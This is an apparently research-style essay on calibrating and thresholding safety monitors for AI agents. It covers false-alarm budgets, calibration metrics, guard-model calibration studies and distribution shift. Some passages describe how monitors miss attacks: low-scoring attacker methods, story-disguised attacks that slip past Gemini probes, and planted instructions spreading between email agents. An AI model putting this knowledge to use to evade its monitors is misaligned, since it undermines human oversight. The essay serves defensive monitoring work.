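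The simple thresholds raised their correct alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. This comparison somewhat favours them because the average delay includes only the errors that a monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches errors that become visible late will look slower.

The second experiment tested the monitors on two datasets of harmful content. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and its score came from a small model fine-tuned on the dataset's training portion. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs. The other dataset contained conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, and its score came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. The monitors stayed within the false-alarm limits there too, but their detection rate was below 80%.

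Changing the score made an even bigger difference in a further test on Mistral's solutions, and it mattered much more than the choice of threshold method. At a limit of about 30%, monitors that used the specialised mathematics model caught more than 90% of the incorrect solutions. Monitors that used Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, caught about half.

These results support the second view's central claim, that the limit holds whether the score is good or bad. They are weaker evidence about agents, because the experiments didn't involve tool calls and the limits in the last test ranged from 5% to 50%. Even a 5% limit per call would mean about 50,000 false alarms a month in the running example.

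### A good ranking can still give useless alarms

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing the predictor with the best ranking can be a mistake, even if the score is used only as a ranking. Its monitor scores an agent's run after every step to predict whether the run is about to fail. During training, a step counts as positive if it is one of the last four steps of a run that fails.

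The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures the quality of the ranking. The curve plots precision against the detection rate. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of positive cases. The monitor's best AUPRC was 0.900 on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, compared with 0.363 for a random ranking. On TerminalBench, which consists of command-line tasks, the monitor scored 0.557, compared with 0.070 for a random ranking.

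The researchers then set the threshold so that at most 10% of successful calibration runs would trigger an alarm. On WebArena, where the AUPRC was much better than on TerminalBench, the monitor caught 28.7% of the failed runs but only 0.7% before the last four steps, so it gave almost no useful warnings. On TerminalBench, it caught 17.8% of the failed runs before the last four steps.

The labels may explain this. About 92% of the WebArena runs failed, and the average run had fewer than nine steps. If a monitor could only detect when a run was about to end, and predicted failure each time, it would be right about 92% of the time. Its AUPRC would be excellent even though it couldn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The false-alarm budget exposes this weakness because it counts alarms on successful runs, and the monitor would also raise alarms near the end of those runs.

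In a separate set of experiments with more WebArena runs, Huang and colleagues changed the label so that every step of a failed run counted as positive. The share of failed runs with an alarm before the final step rose from 51% to 66%. The average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm rose from 3.5% to 40%, with missed runs counted as zero. The false-alarm rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Neither a calibration map nor a different threshold could have made up for the earlier label, which trained the monitor to raise alarms near the end of a run.

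The same experiments include an example of a limit that holds only on average. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service dialogues, the researchers used 718 successful runs to set a 10% limit. All three versions of the monitor, trained from different random starting points, exceeded it on new runs, averaging 12.3%. Chance could explain this, because the three versions shared one calibration set and one test set, but an operator who had promised users a 10% limit would still have exceeded it.

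### Thresholds from error weights

Google DeepMind's method for Gemini falls between the two views. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that check users' prompts, not an agent's actions, for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers leave the probe's score uncalibrated and choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than setting a false-alarm budget. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, where the researchers consider an occasional mistake acceptable.

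The validation data contains only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the threshold depends on the ratio of 50 to 5, which makes one percentage point of false alarms count as much as ten points of missed attacks. The number of false alarms that equals one missed attack depends on the base rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a million prompts would include 1,000 attacks. One point of false alarms would be 9,990 prompts and ten points of misses would be 100 attacks, so one missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms. That is nearly the ratio of $500 to $5 in the running example. If only one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the same weights would make a missed attack count as much as about 10,000 false alarms. An operator who uses these weights on a service with a different base rate is therefore making a different judgement about how harmful a missed attack is compared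 with a false alarm.

The researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one go through, prompts above the upper one trigger an alarm, and a language model judges those in between. The simplest version sets the two thresholds at equal distances from the original one. A better version moves them independently, using validation data to find the pairs with the lowest error at each level of cost. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. The researchers separately report that the combination can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

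The cascade weakens the argument that choosing among several responses requires calibrated probabilities, because Kramár and colleagues found workable cut-offs without them by searching directly on labelled examples. However, the search needs examples of attacks, just as a calibration map does, and it would have to be repeated if the weights or the language model's cost changed. With calibrated probabilities, the operator could recalculate the cut-offs from the new values.

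A threshold chosen this way can also fail on unfamiliar input. One probe with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on short ordinary prompts flagged 82% of very long ones. The probe the researchers selected for further tests flagged only 1.2% of the very long prompts, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

### The price hidden in a budget

Defenders of the first view can rightly reply that a limit on false alarms guarantees nothing about missed harm or precision. Even a monitor that assigns scores at random can satisfy a 1% limit. In the running example, it would raise about 10,000 alarms a month, catch ten of the 1,000 unsafe calls and have a precision of 0.1%. The result with Llama Guard is a milder case, in which every false-alarm limit held but more than a fifth of the harmful conversations went undetected.

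Like any other way of setting a threshold, a budget also implies a price for each missed call. To calculate the price, suppose that the raw scores of safe calls follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of unsafe calls have the same spread and an average of 3.17. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the false-alarm rate of 1% and detection rate of 80% from the running example. At exactly that score, unsafe calls are

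exp(3.17 × 2.33 − 3.17²/2) ≈ 10.5

times as common, relative to their total number, as safe ones. Multiplying by the base odds of 1 to 999 gives a risk of about 1.04%. Reviewing calls at the threshold therefore costs $5 / 0.0104, or about $480, for each unsafe call caught. An operator who draws the line there acts as if an unsafe call did $480 of damage.

The same predictor implies very different prices under other budgets. The last column adds the cost of all reviews to $500 for every missed call:

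| False-alarm budget | Detection rate | Risk at the threshold | Implied price of a missed call | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 10.6% | $47 | $242,000 |
| 0.5% | 72% | 2.26% | $221 | $167,000 |
| 1% | 80% | 1.04% | $480 | $154,000 |
| 2% | 87% | 0.44% | $1,135 | $170,000 |
| 5% | 94% | 0.12% | $4,100 | $286,000 |

A budget of 0.1% costs $88,000 more per month than a budget of 1%, because it would be appropriate for a loss of $47 and the actual loss is $500. The operator can't learn this from safe calls alone, because the detection rate and the risk at the threshold both depend on unsafe calls.

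But the table also supports the second view, because the total cost changes slowly around the best budget. Halving or doubling the 1% budget adds only about 10% to the total, so an operator with a rough idea of the costs doesn't need precise probabilities. The budget may also be a real constraint rather than a substitute for costs. If the reviewers can handle only 5,700 calls a month, the threshold has to be near the one in the 0.5% row, whatever an unsafe call costs. In that case, the implied price can still help the operator decide whether to hire. At $221 per unsafe call caught and a loss of $500 for each one missed, another reviewer would pay for itself.

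An operator who cares most about missed harm can limit that instead. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same method works with unsafe calibration cases. For a score for which high means risky, the operator chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(m + 1)/(n₀ + 1) ≤ β,

where n₀ is the number of unsafe calibration cases, m is the number of them that wouldn't trigger an alarm, and β is the limit on the share of unsafe cases missed. In the mathematics experiment, this limit held as well, but strict limits on missed errors led to many false alarms.

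The minimum sample sizes are the same as before, but they now count only unsafe cases. A 5% limit on missed unsafe cases needs 19 unsafe cases to hold on average and 59 to hold with 95% confidence. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding them through random reviews would cost about $95,000 and $295,000 respectively, so the second view no longer needs less data once the operator wants a guarantee about missed harm. In the example with normal scores, missing only 5% of unsafe calls would also mean a false-alarm rate of about 6.4%, so meeting both that limit and a 1% false-alarm budget would require a better predictor.

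## Checking calibration when unsafe actions are rare

An operator who sets a 1% threshold by weighing the harm of missed unsafe calls against the burden of false alarms assumes that about one in a hundred calls scored 1% is unsafe. Defenders of false-alarm budgets doubt that anyone can confirm this when only one call in a thousand is unsafe. The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), does little to confirm it because it averages over all calls, nearly all of which are harmless.

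### How ECE hides errors in the high scores

The monitor in the running example raises an alarm on 10,790 of a million calls (about 1.1%), and 800 of those 10,790 (7.4%) are unsafe. Suppose it gives every flagged call a score of 37.4%, which is 30 points too high, and its other scores are right. The operator would expect reviewers to find 4,037 unsafe calls among the flagged ones, but they would find 800. Yet the ECE would be 0.011 × 0.30, or about 0.003, which is lower than the 0.005 of the corrected prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*.

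The problem is much easier to see as a ratio. The monitor's scores add up to 4,237 expected unsafe calls a month, 4.2 times the actual number. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error is never smaller than the gap between the average score and the observed rate, so if the totals differ, the monitor is miscalibrated. Matching totals don't prove that it is well calibrated, because scores that are too high on some calls can cancel out scores that are too low on others.

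Bins can hide errors in the same way. The most popular version of ECE uses 15 bins of equal width, according to Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. The lowest bin covers scores from 0 to 6.7%, which can include almost every call an agent makes. Suppose a monitor gives 10,000 calls a score of 5% and the other 990,000 a score of about 0.05%:

| Score | Calls | Expected unsafe | Actually unsafe |
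|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.05% | 990,000 | 500 | 950 |

Both groups fall in the lowest bin, where 1,000 unsafe calls are expected and 1,000 occur, so the ECE is zero. With a 1% threshold, the operator would spend $50,000 reviewing the first group and prevent $25,000 of damage. Even if each group had its own bin, the ECE would be only 0.0009.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases give a more accurate estimate than bins of equal width. But 15 bins are too few for a monitor. Each would hold about 67,000 of a million calls, so the top bin would mix the 10,790 alarms with some 56,000 calls that didn't trigger one. With 100 bins, the top bin would contain only alarms.

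Scores that never vary can also have a low ECE, as with the monitor that gave every call 0.1%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two code-review agents. One is 70% confident about every submission, while the other gives 95% to correct submissions and 30% to incorrect ones. If 70% of the submissions are correct, the first agent has an ECE of zero and the second an ECE of 0.125, although only the second agent's scores help decide which submissions to check. The second agent has the better Brier score, at 0.029 compared with 0.21 for the first. Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and log loss as their main measures for this reason.

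### Chance alone produces calibration error

In a small sample, even a perfectly calibrated score has an ECE above zero. If ten calls each have a 30% risk, two or four of them may well turn out to be unsafe, and ECE counts either result as an error of ten points. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. The average gap that chance produces in a bin of n calls with risk p is roughly

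0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 examples each time and scores distributed like those of an image classifier. The ECE was consistently too high. In their tests, the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it hard to tell a good correction from a mediocre one. They also compared three calibration methods on ten image classifiers, using a more careful estimate of the true error to decide which method was best for each. The method with the lowest ECE matched that choice for only three of the ten.

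They propose using equal-count bins and increasing their number for as long as the observed rate keeps rising from each bin to the next. This version led to the same choice of method as the careful estimate for seven of the ten classifiers. An older alternative estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it, which works better when the model is already well calibrated. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives the number of bins that minimises its upper bound on the bias. None of these remedies solves the main problem for a monitor, which is that ECE gives the rare high scores very little weight even when it is estimated accurately.

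Test sets in current work can be small. Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS, a monitor that scores an agent's plan, on 128 examples and report that Platt scaling lowered its ECE from 0.085 to 0.013. They used 15 bins, so each bin held fewer than nine examples on average. If the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, even a perfectly calibrated monitor would have an ECE of about 0.11 in such a test from chance alone. The much lower result suggests that most scores were close to 0 or 1, where chance adds little to the ECE. Hossain and colleagues treat their reliability diagram as only a qualitative check because some bins contain so few examples.

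### What the Brier score and log loss add

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the decomposition of the Brier score that Murphy published in 1973, which has the same three parts as the one by Dimitriadis and colleagues. If n_k of N calls share the score p_k, a fraction o_k of them are unsafe, and the base rate is ō, then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

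In order, the terms are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For the monitor that scores its alarms 30 points too high, the results are:

| Monitor | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call scored 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| Alarms scored 7.4% | 0 | 0.000058 | 0.000999 | 0.000941 |
| Alarms scored 37.4% | 0.000971 | 0.000058 | 0.000999 | 0.001912 |

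The miscalibration looks tiny, as it does in the ECE, but here the operator can see that it is about 17 times as large as the discrimination. As probabilities, these scores are therefore worse than giving every call the base rate. The ranking is still useful, and a calibration map could lower the Brier score to the value in the middle row.

But the Brier score squares each error, so it gives little weight to errors among small probabilities. The overconfident predictor from the earlier example scores calls with a true risk of 5% at 0.28%. If 10,000 of the month's calls were like this, leaving them unreviewed would cost the operator a net $200,000, but the error would add only 0.00002 to the Brier score, or 2% of the uncertainty term. Log loss would rise by 0.001, or about 12% of the log loss of a constant score at the base rate. Log loss is therefore the better overall measure for a monitor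 with a low threshold.

### Checks for the range that matters

Even with an average over all calls, the developer still needs to check the scores near and above the threshold. Errors there are hard to see on an ordinary reliability diagram. If the diagram is 10 cm square, a 1% threshold is 1 mm from the left edge. The group scored 5% with a true risk of 0.5% would be only 4.5 mm below the diagonal, even though its scores are ten times too high. If both axes use log-odds, a tenfold error in the odds is the same distance from the diagonal everywhere on the plot. The observed log-odds of a bin with no unsafe calls is minus infinity, so the developer should plot only the upper limit for that bin's rate.

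The calibration slope and intercept summarise the same plot in two numbers. The developer takes the monitor's scores s for a fresh set of labelled calls and fits the observed risk r with

ln(r / (1 − r)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)).

This is Platt scaling used as a test. A calibrated monitor has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. For the predictor that doubles the log-odds, the slope is 0.5. The developer can test the overall level separately by fixing b at 1 and fitting only a. The true odds are then e^a times the reported odds on average, so an intercept of 0.7 means the risk is about twice what the monitor reports.

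A developer can estimate these two numbers from surprisingly few unsafe calls. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, ten unsafe calls and plenty of safe ones would determine the slope to within about 0.3 and the overall level to within a factor of two. That is precise enough to detect the doubling of the log-odds. But a straight line can't reveal a plateau like the one at 40% in the earlier example of destructive commands.

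The most direct check of the high scores is to count how many alarms are for unsafe calls and calculate an exact interval for the rate. Suppose the developer labels 10,000 random calls, about ten of which are unsafe. The monitor would raise an alarm on about 108 calls, including eight of the unsafe ones, for an observed rate of 7.4%. The binomial distribution gives a 95% interval of 3.3% to 14.1%. If the true rate were 3.3%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of eight or more unsafe calls among the 108 alarms, and if it were 14.1%, there would be the same chance of eight or fewer.

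The interval is wide, but it rules out the stated 37.4%. It depends only on the 108 alarms, which reviewers examine anyway, so the operator can check the high scores with almost no extra work. After a month, with 800 unsafe calls among 10,790 alarms, the interval would narrow to between 6.9% and 7.9%. This assumes that reviewers judge the calls correctly and that the calls are independent, but repeated calls from one task are not independent.

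Calls that don't trigger an alarm are much harder to check. The other 9,892 calls in the sample would contain about two unsafe ones. If the developer finds exactly two, the 95% interval for the number of unsafe calls the monitor misses each month is 24 to about 720. The true number is 200, but the operator couldn't tell whether the detection rate was 97% or 53%. An operator who sets the threshold from a false-alarm budget has the same problem.

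### How many unsafe calls a check needs

As with fitting a calibration map, precision depends mainly on the number of unsafe calls. The number of reviews needed to find them depends on where the developer looks:

| Unsafe calls found | 95% range for the true rate (observed rate = 1) | Random calls to review | Calls scored near 1% to review | Alarms to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 to 2.9 | 3,000 | 300 | 40 |
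| 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 135 |
| 30 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 405 |
| 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,350 |

The last three columns assume risks of 0.1%, 1% and 7.4%. Choosing calls by their score doesn't distort the check, because calibration concerns the share of unsafe calls at a given score. (Adding known unsafe calls to the sample does distort it, and the developer then has to correct for the change in the base rate.)

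Reviewing 1,000 calls scored near 1% costs $5,000 and shows whether the predicted risk is right to within about a factor of two. That is often good enough, because costs change slowly around the best threshold, so it partly answers the objection to calibrated probabilities. Reducing the error to 20% would cost $50,000, and the operator would have to repeat the check whenever the predictor or the agent's work changed. The objection is stronger for low scores. Confirming that calls scored 0.01% have that risk means reviewing about 100,000 of them to find ten unsafe ones, which costs $500,000.

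### What tests of guard models have found

Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The standard early study of their calibration is *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models on 12 benchmarks and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 4.4% to 68.1%. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several models, including WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard, assigned at least 90% confidence to most of their answers.

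Calibration varied greatly with the input. WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) very well, but its ECE on them was 34.9%. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from another model, Solar.

Both ends of the 4.4–68.1% range come from benchmarks that consist entirely of harmful prompts. On such a benchmark, a model gets a perfect ECE by labeling everything unsafe with full confidence. This also helps explain the mixed results of contextual calibration, one of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tested, which needs no labels. The developer gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and divides its later probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" by the ones it gave for that input. WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability of "safe" to a single space, so the correction multiplies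 the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 for every prompt. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on one benchmark of harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains harmless ones. A shift like that could severely damage an agent monitor's calibration, because almost every call it scores is safe.

Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six models tested. On responses it often raised ECE, in MD-Judge's case from 11.4% to 33.3%. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, but by only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. Hu fitted temperatures for general-purpose models on half of a pooled test set and evaluated them on the other half, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Temperature scaling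 seems to work much better when the calibration set resembles the test set.

Newer guard models haven't solved the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* reports these averages over seven benchmarks:

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |

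Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times its log loss. Assigning every item a 50% chance of being unsafe would give a log loss of 0.69, so Llama Guard 4 must make some of its mistakes with extreme confidence. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, compares how well a text fits the label "safe" with how well it fits "unsafe", instead of predicting the label directly. It has the best average on all three measures, though its ECE ranges from 0.02 to 0.16 across the benchmarks.

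The most relevant recent results for agents are in *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which tested guard models on records of agents' actions and on content judged against a written policy. Every public guard model tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar type of input. *UniGuard* then trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. The training penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar types of input, the average ECE fell by 35 points. Better calibration explains only part of this drop, because the model also classified far more cases correctly, and that alone reduces the ECE of a confident model.

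These tests provide little information about calibration when harmful items are rare. Hu's test set is about half harmful, but he reports results for harmful and harmless items separately, which allows a rough estimate of ECE at other base rates. OLMo-2-7B has an ECE of 0.127 overall and 0.063 on harmless items. If only one item in a thousand were harmful, its overall ECE would fall to about 0.06. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags too many harmless items, has an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, so its overall ECE would rise from 0.37 to about 0.73. OLMo would then have a much lower ECE than Llama, although it would still miss 54% of the harmful items.

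### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Evidence from real agents is scarcer. In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published an account of a detector for dangerous activity by AI agents, tested on records of its own internal use. The detector reads a whole session, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and their results, and looks mainly for users who direct an agent toward a cyberattack or other unauthorised goal. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that it had flagged:

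| Outcome of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

The precision is 21 out of 610, or 3.4%, with an exact 95% interval of 2.1% to 5.2%. If all 28 undecided sessions turned out to be dangerous, precision would be 8.0%, so the undecided sessions add more uncertainty than sampling error does. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake writes that the type of activity and the model's confidence were "poor substitutes for context".

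At the running example's cost ratio of 100 to 1, reviews with a precision of 3.4% would be worthwhile on average, so that precision doesn't mean the threshold is wrong. But reviewing an entire session in depth probably costs far more than $5, and Snowflake doesn't give the cost of the reviews or the incidents.

The result also doesn't show that the detector is miscalibrated, because Snowflake doesn't publish the scores. If the average score for the 610 sessions was 3.4%, the detector was right on average, but an average of 90% would mean extreme overconfidence. Snowflake warns that the results don't measure the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector itself selected the sessions. Without a review of unflagged sessions, the detection rate and the base rate remain unknown.

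The same account mentions an accuracy of 98.2% for fast models that Snowflake plans to use. If one session in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. A more informative check than accuracy would be to group the 610 reviewed sessions by score and compare each group's average score with the share confirmed, which could be done without any further reviews.

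## When deployment differs from the calibration data

A risk score can pass every check on one month's calls and be wrong the next, because the agent gets new tasks, users find new uses for it and attackers change their methods. Defenders of false-alarm budgets are right that a threshold is more reliable than a probability when only the base rate changes, but both become unreliable when the agent's ordinary work changes.

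### Correcting for a new base rate

Let π be the base rate and x the features of a call. By Bayes' theorem,

P(unsafe | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor on the right is how much more common such calls are among unsafe calls than among safe ones. If it stays the same while the base rate goes from π to π′, only the second factor changes, so

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

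Suppose a developer trains and calibrates a predictor on a balanced set, where half the calls are unsafe and the prior odds are 1 to 1. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999. A score of 90 means odds of 9 to 1 on the balanced set, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a risk of about 0.9%. A 1% risk threshold corresponds to odds of 999/99 on the balanced set, or about 10.1 to 1, which is a score of about 91.

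| Score on the balanced set | 50 | 90 | 91 | 99 | 99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at a 0.1% base rate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 50% |

Every call worth reviewing falls in the top nine points of the old scale. With the normally distributed scores from the earlier example, an operator who skipped the correction and reviewed every call scoring above 1 would review about 447,000 calls a month at a cost of $2.2 million.

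The correction is exact under label shift, meaning that the base rate changes while safe and unsafe calls each keep the same distribution of features. A developer who balances a dataset by drawing at random from each class creates label shift on purpose, so the correction fits that case well. In a live service, label shift would occur if the same attack became ten times as frequent while ordinary work went on as before. It would not hold if attackers switched to a different tool, or if a new customer's harmless work resembled an attack.

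### What a false-alarm threshold keeps

Take the monitor from the running example, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, and change nothing but the base rate:

| Base rate | Alarms per million calls | Precision | Risk at the threshold | Implied price of a missed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,079 | 0.8% | 0.10% | about $4,800 |
| 0.1% | 10,790 | 7.4% | 1.04% | $480 |
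| 1% | 17,900 | 45% | 9.6% | $52 |

The false-alarm rate is 1% in every row because the safe calls have not changed, but the probability is wrong in two of the three rows. When the base rate rises to 1%, a call that the monitor gave a 1.04% risk has a true risk of 9.6%. By its own standard, the second view therefore does better in this case.

A threshold can still meet the limit on false alarms but no longer be a sensible choice. At a base rate of 1%, the old threshold misses 2,000 unsafe calls and leads to a total cost of about $1,090,000 a month. Moving it to a corrected risk of 1% would increase the number of calls reviewed from 17,900 to about 65,000, but it would catch 94% of the unsafe calls and reduce the total cost to about $609,000.

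An operator who keeps using uncorrected probabilities makes the same mistake, because a fixed cut-off on an unchanged score stops the same calls however the operator interprets the score. But an operator who reads the score as a probability has a formula for moving the cut-off once someone has estimated the new base rate, whereas a false-alarm budget gives no reason to move it.

### Estimating the base rate without labels

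Under label shift, the operator can estimate the new base rate from the number of alarms. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and A the share of all calls that trigger an alarm, then A = πD + (1 − π)F, and so

π = (A − F) / (D − F).

If the alarm share rises from 1.08% to 1.79%, the estimated base rate is (0.0179 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 1%. A more thorough method corrects every score using the current estimate of the base rate, averages the corrected scores to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

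But the monitor would also raise 17,900 alarms if the base rate stayed at 0.1% and new kinds of safe work pushed the false-alarm rate up to 1.71%. The formula would still put the base rate at 1%, ten times the true value, and the operator would lower the threshold when they should raise it. Reviewing some of the alarms would show which change had happened, because about 45% would be for unsafe calls if the base rate had risen, but only 4.5% if the false-alarm rate had.

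Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem has no general solution. For example, all the new calls could look identical and have a true risk of either 25% or 75%. The old labels and the new unlabelled calls are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must return the same score in both, and that score is at least 25 points off in one of them.

Their experiments show how much the method depends on the assumption that only the share of correct answers changes. In a simulation where this held, the iterative method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and knowing the true base rates would have lowered it to 0.173. They then applied the method to real changes of task, with a Platt map fitted on one task, such as mathematics, and used on another, such as summarisation. The corrected probabilities were worse than the language models' raw estimates in 49% of cases, compared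 with 34% for the same map without the correction. Having only 16 unlabelled scores in each case probably hurt the method, but moving from mathematics to summarisation also changes much more than how often an answer is right.

### When safe work itself changes

Suppose an agent starts doing infrastructure tasks, where deleting and overwriting are routine, and the average score of its safe calls rises by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, as before, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to 3.4%, or from 10,000 false alarms a month to about 34,000. The risk at the threshold falls from 1.04% to 0.37%. The false-alarm rate is then about three times its limit and the calibrated probability about three times the actual risk, and no single base-rate correction fixes both errors.

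| What changes | False-alarm rate at a fixed threshold | Detection rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Stays the same | Stays the same | Wrong, but one number corrects it |
| Safe calls | Changes | Stays the same | Wrong |
| Unsafe calls | Stays the same | Changes | Wrong |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous for a team that tracks only false alarms. If attackers find a method that receives low scores, the false-alarm rate stays within budget and the number of alarms falls slightly, which the team could mistake for an improvement.

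*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) illustrates the middle row. It tests DonkeyRail, a classifier that measures how closely an email agent's reply matches the messages the agent has retrieved. Close matches are suspicious because a malicious instruction can spread when one agent copies it into a message that another agent reads. But they also occur whenever a user asks the agent to quote a message or reuse an old template.

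Xiao set the threshold from 192 legitimate replies, using a rule that allowed at most three alerts, and none of the replies triggered one. The test used 192 new legitimate replies from each of two models. The four kinds of task were the same (acknowledging, quoting, paraphrasing and reusing a template), but the requests were worded differently and the stored messages had new formats. Alerts were triggered by 15 of the replies from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 of those from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%).

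Raising the threshold also made the monitor much worse at catching harmful replies. To measure this, Xiao passed replies along a chain of agents and counted a reply as harmful if it made two later agents carry out a planted instruction. The classifier caught 11 of Luna's 19 harmful replies at the default threshold, but only one at the higher threshold.

Xiao changed the request wording and the message formats together, so it's unclear which caused the extra alerts. Sampling error may explain some of Luna's extra alerts. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, and if replies to the same template get similar scores, the full set amounts to little more than 24 independent cases. With 24 cases, even the conformal rule can't guarantee an average false-alert rate below 1/25, or 4%. But that is not nearly enough to explain Luna's rate of 35.9%. In an earlier version of the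 experiment, where calibration and test replies shared their templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alerts.

### Carrying a map from one kind of work to another

A developer who adds a new kind of task can keep the old map, refit it or go back to the raw scores. Afrin and Shihab compared these options for their eight small answer-grading models, in 448 transfers between tasks. Each map in the first three rows comes from 24 labelled answers to one other task:

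| Map | Source of the labels | Average change in Brier score | Share made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling probably transfers to new tasks better than Platt scaling because these models were overconfident on most tasks. Platt scaling also fits how often answers were right in the old task, and that rate differs in the new one. Temperature scaling doesn't have this advantage with a predictor trained on a balanced set, because the overall level of predicted risk also needs correcting.

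Using a Platt map fitted on another task is riskier when the predictor's raw probabilities are already good. Four larger judges had better raw probabilities than the original eight, and a map from another task made those probabilities worse in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best raw probabilities of all, such a map raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average. Fitting Platt scaling on 16 answers from the new task lowered the score by the same amount.

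Another remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones. It works if the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the old data include inputs like the new ones. In a simulation that met both conditions, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real tasks, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting, because the questions were so different that a simple text classifier could tell the old task from the new one almost perfectly. A monitor is more likely to meet these conditions if its users shift gradually from one mix of familiar tasks to another.

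Sometimes the direction of the score changes as well. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to price insurance for agents. The method scores each action on five properties, including how irreversible it is and how much it affects, and combines the scores into one number R for the whole run. A sigmoid with slope a and intercept b then converts R to a probability of failure, as in Platt scaling. With the paper's default values, a run that only reads files gets a failure probability of 4.7%, and one that also migrates a production database gets 22%.

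Xu and colleagues argue that a and b have to be fitted separately for each domain and that even the sign of a may change. Coding agents tend to fail after risky actions. Customer-service agents can fail by doing too little, when a policy stops them from acting, so a low R may go with failure. If it does, a new intercept can't help. A threshold recalibrated on successful runs would still keep false alarms within the limit, but it would flag successful runs more often than failed ones.

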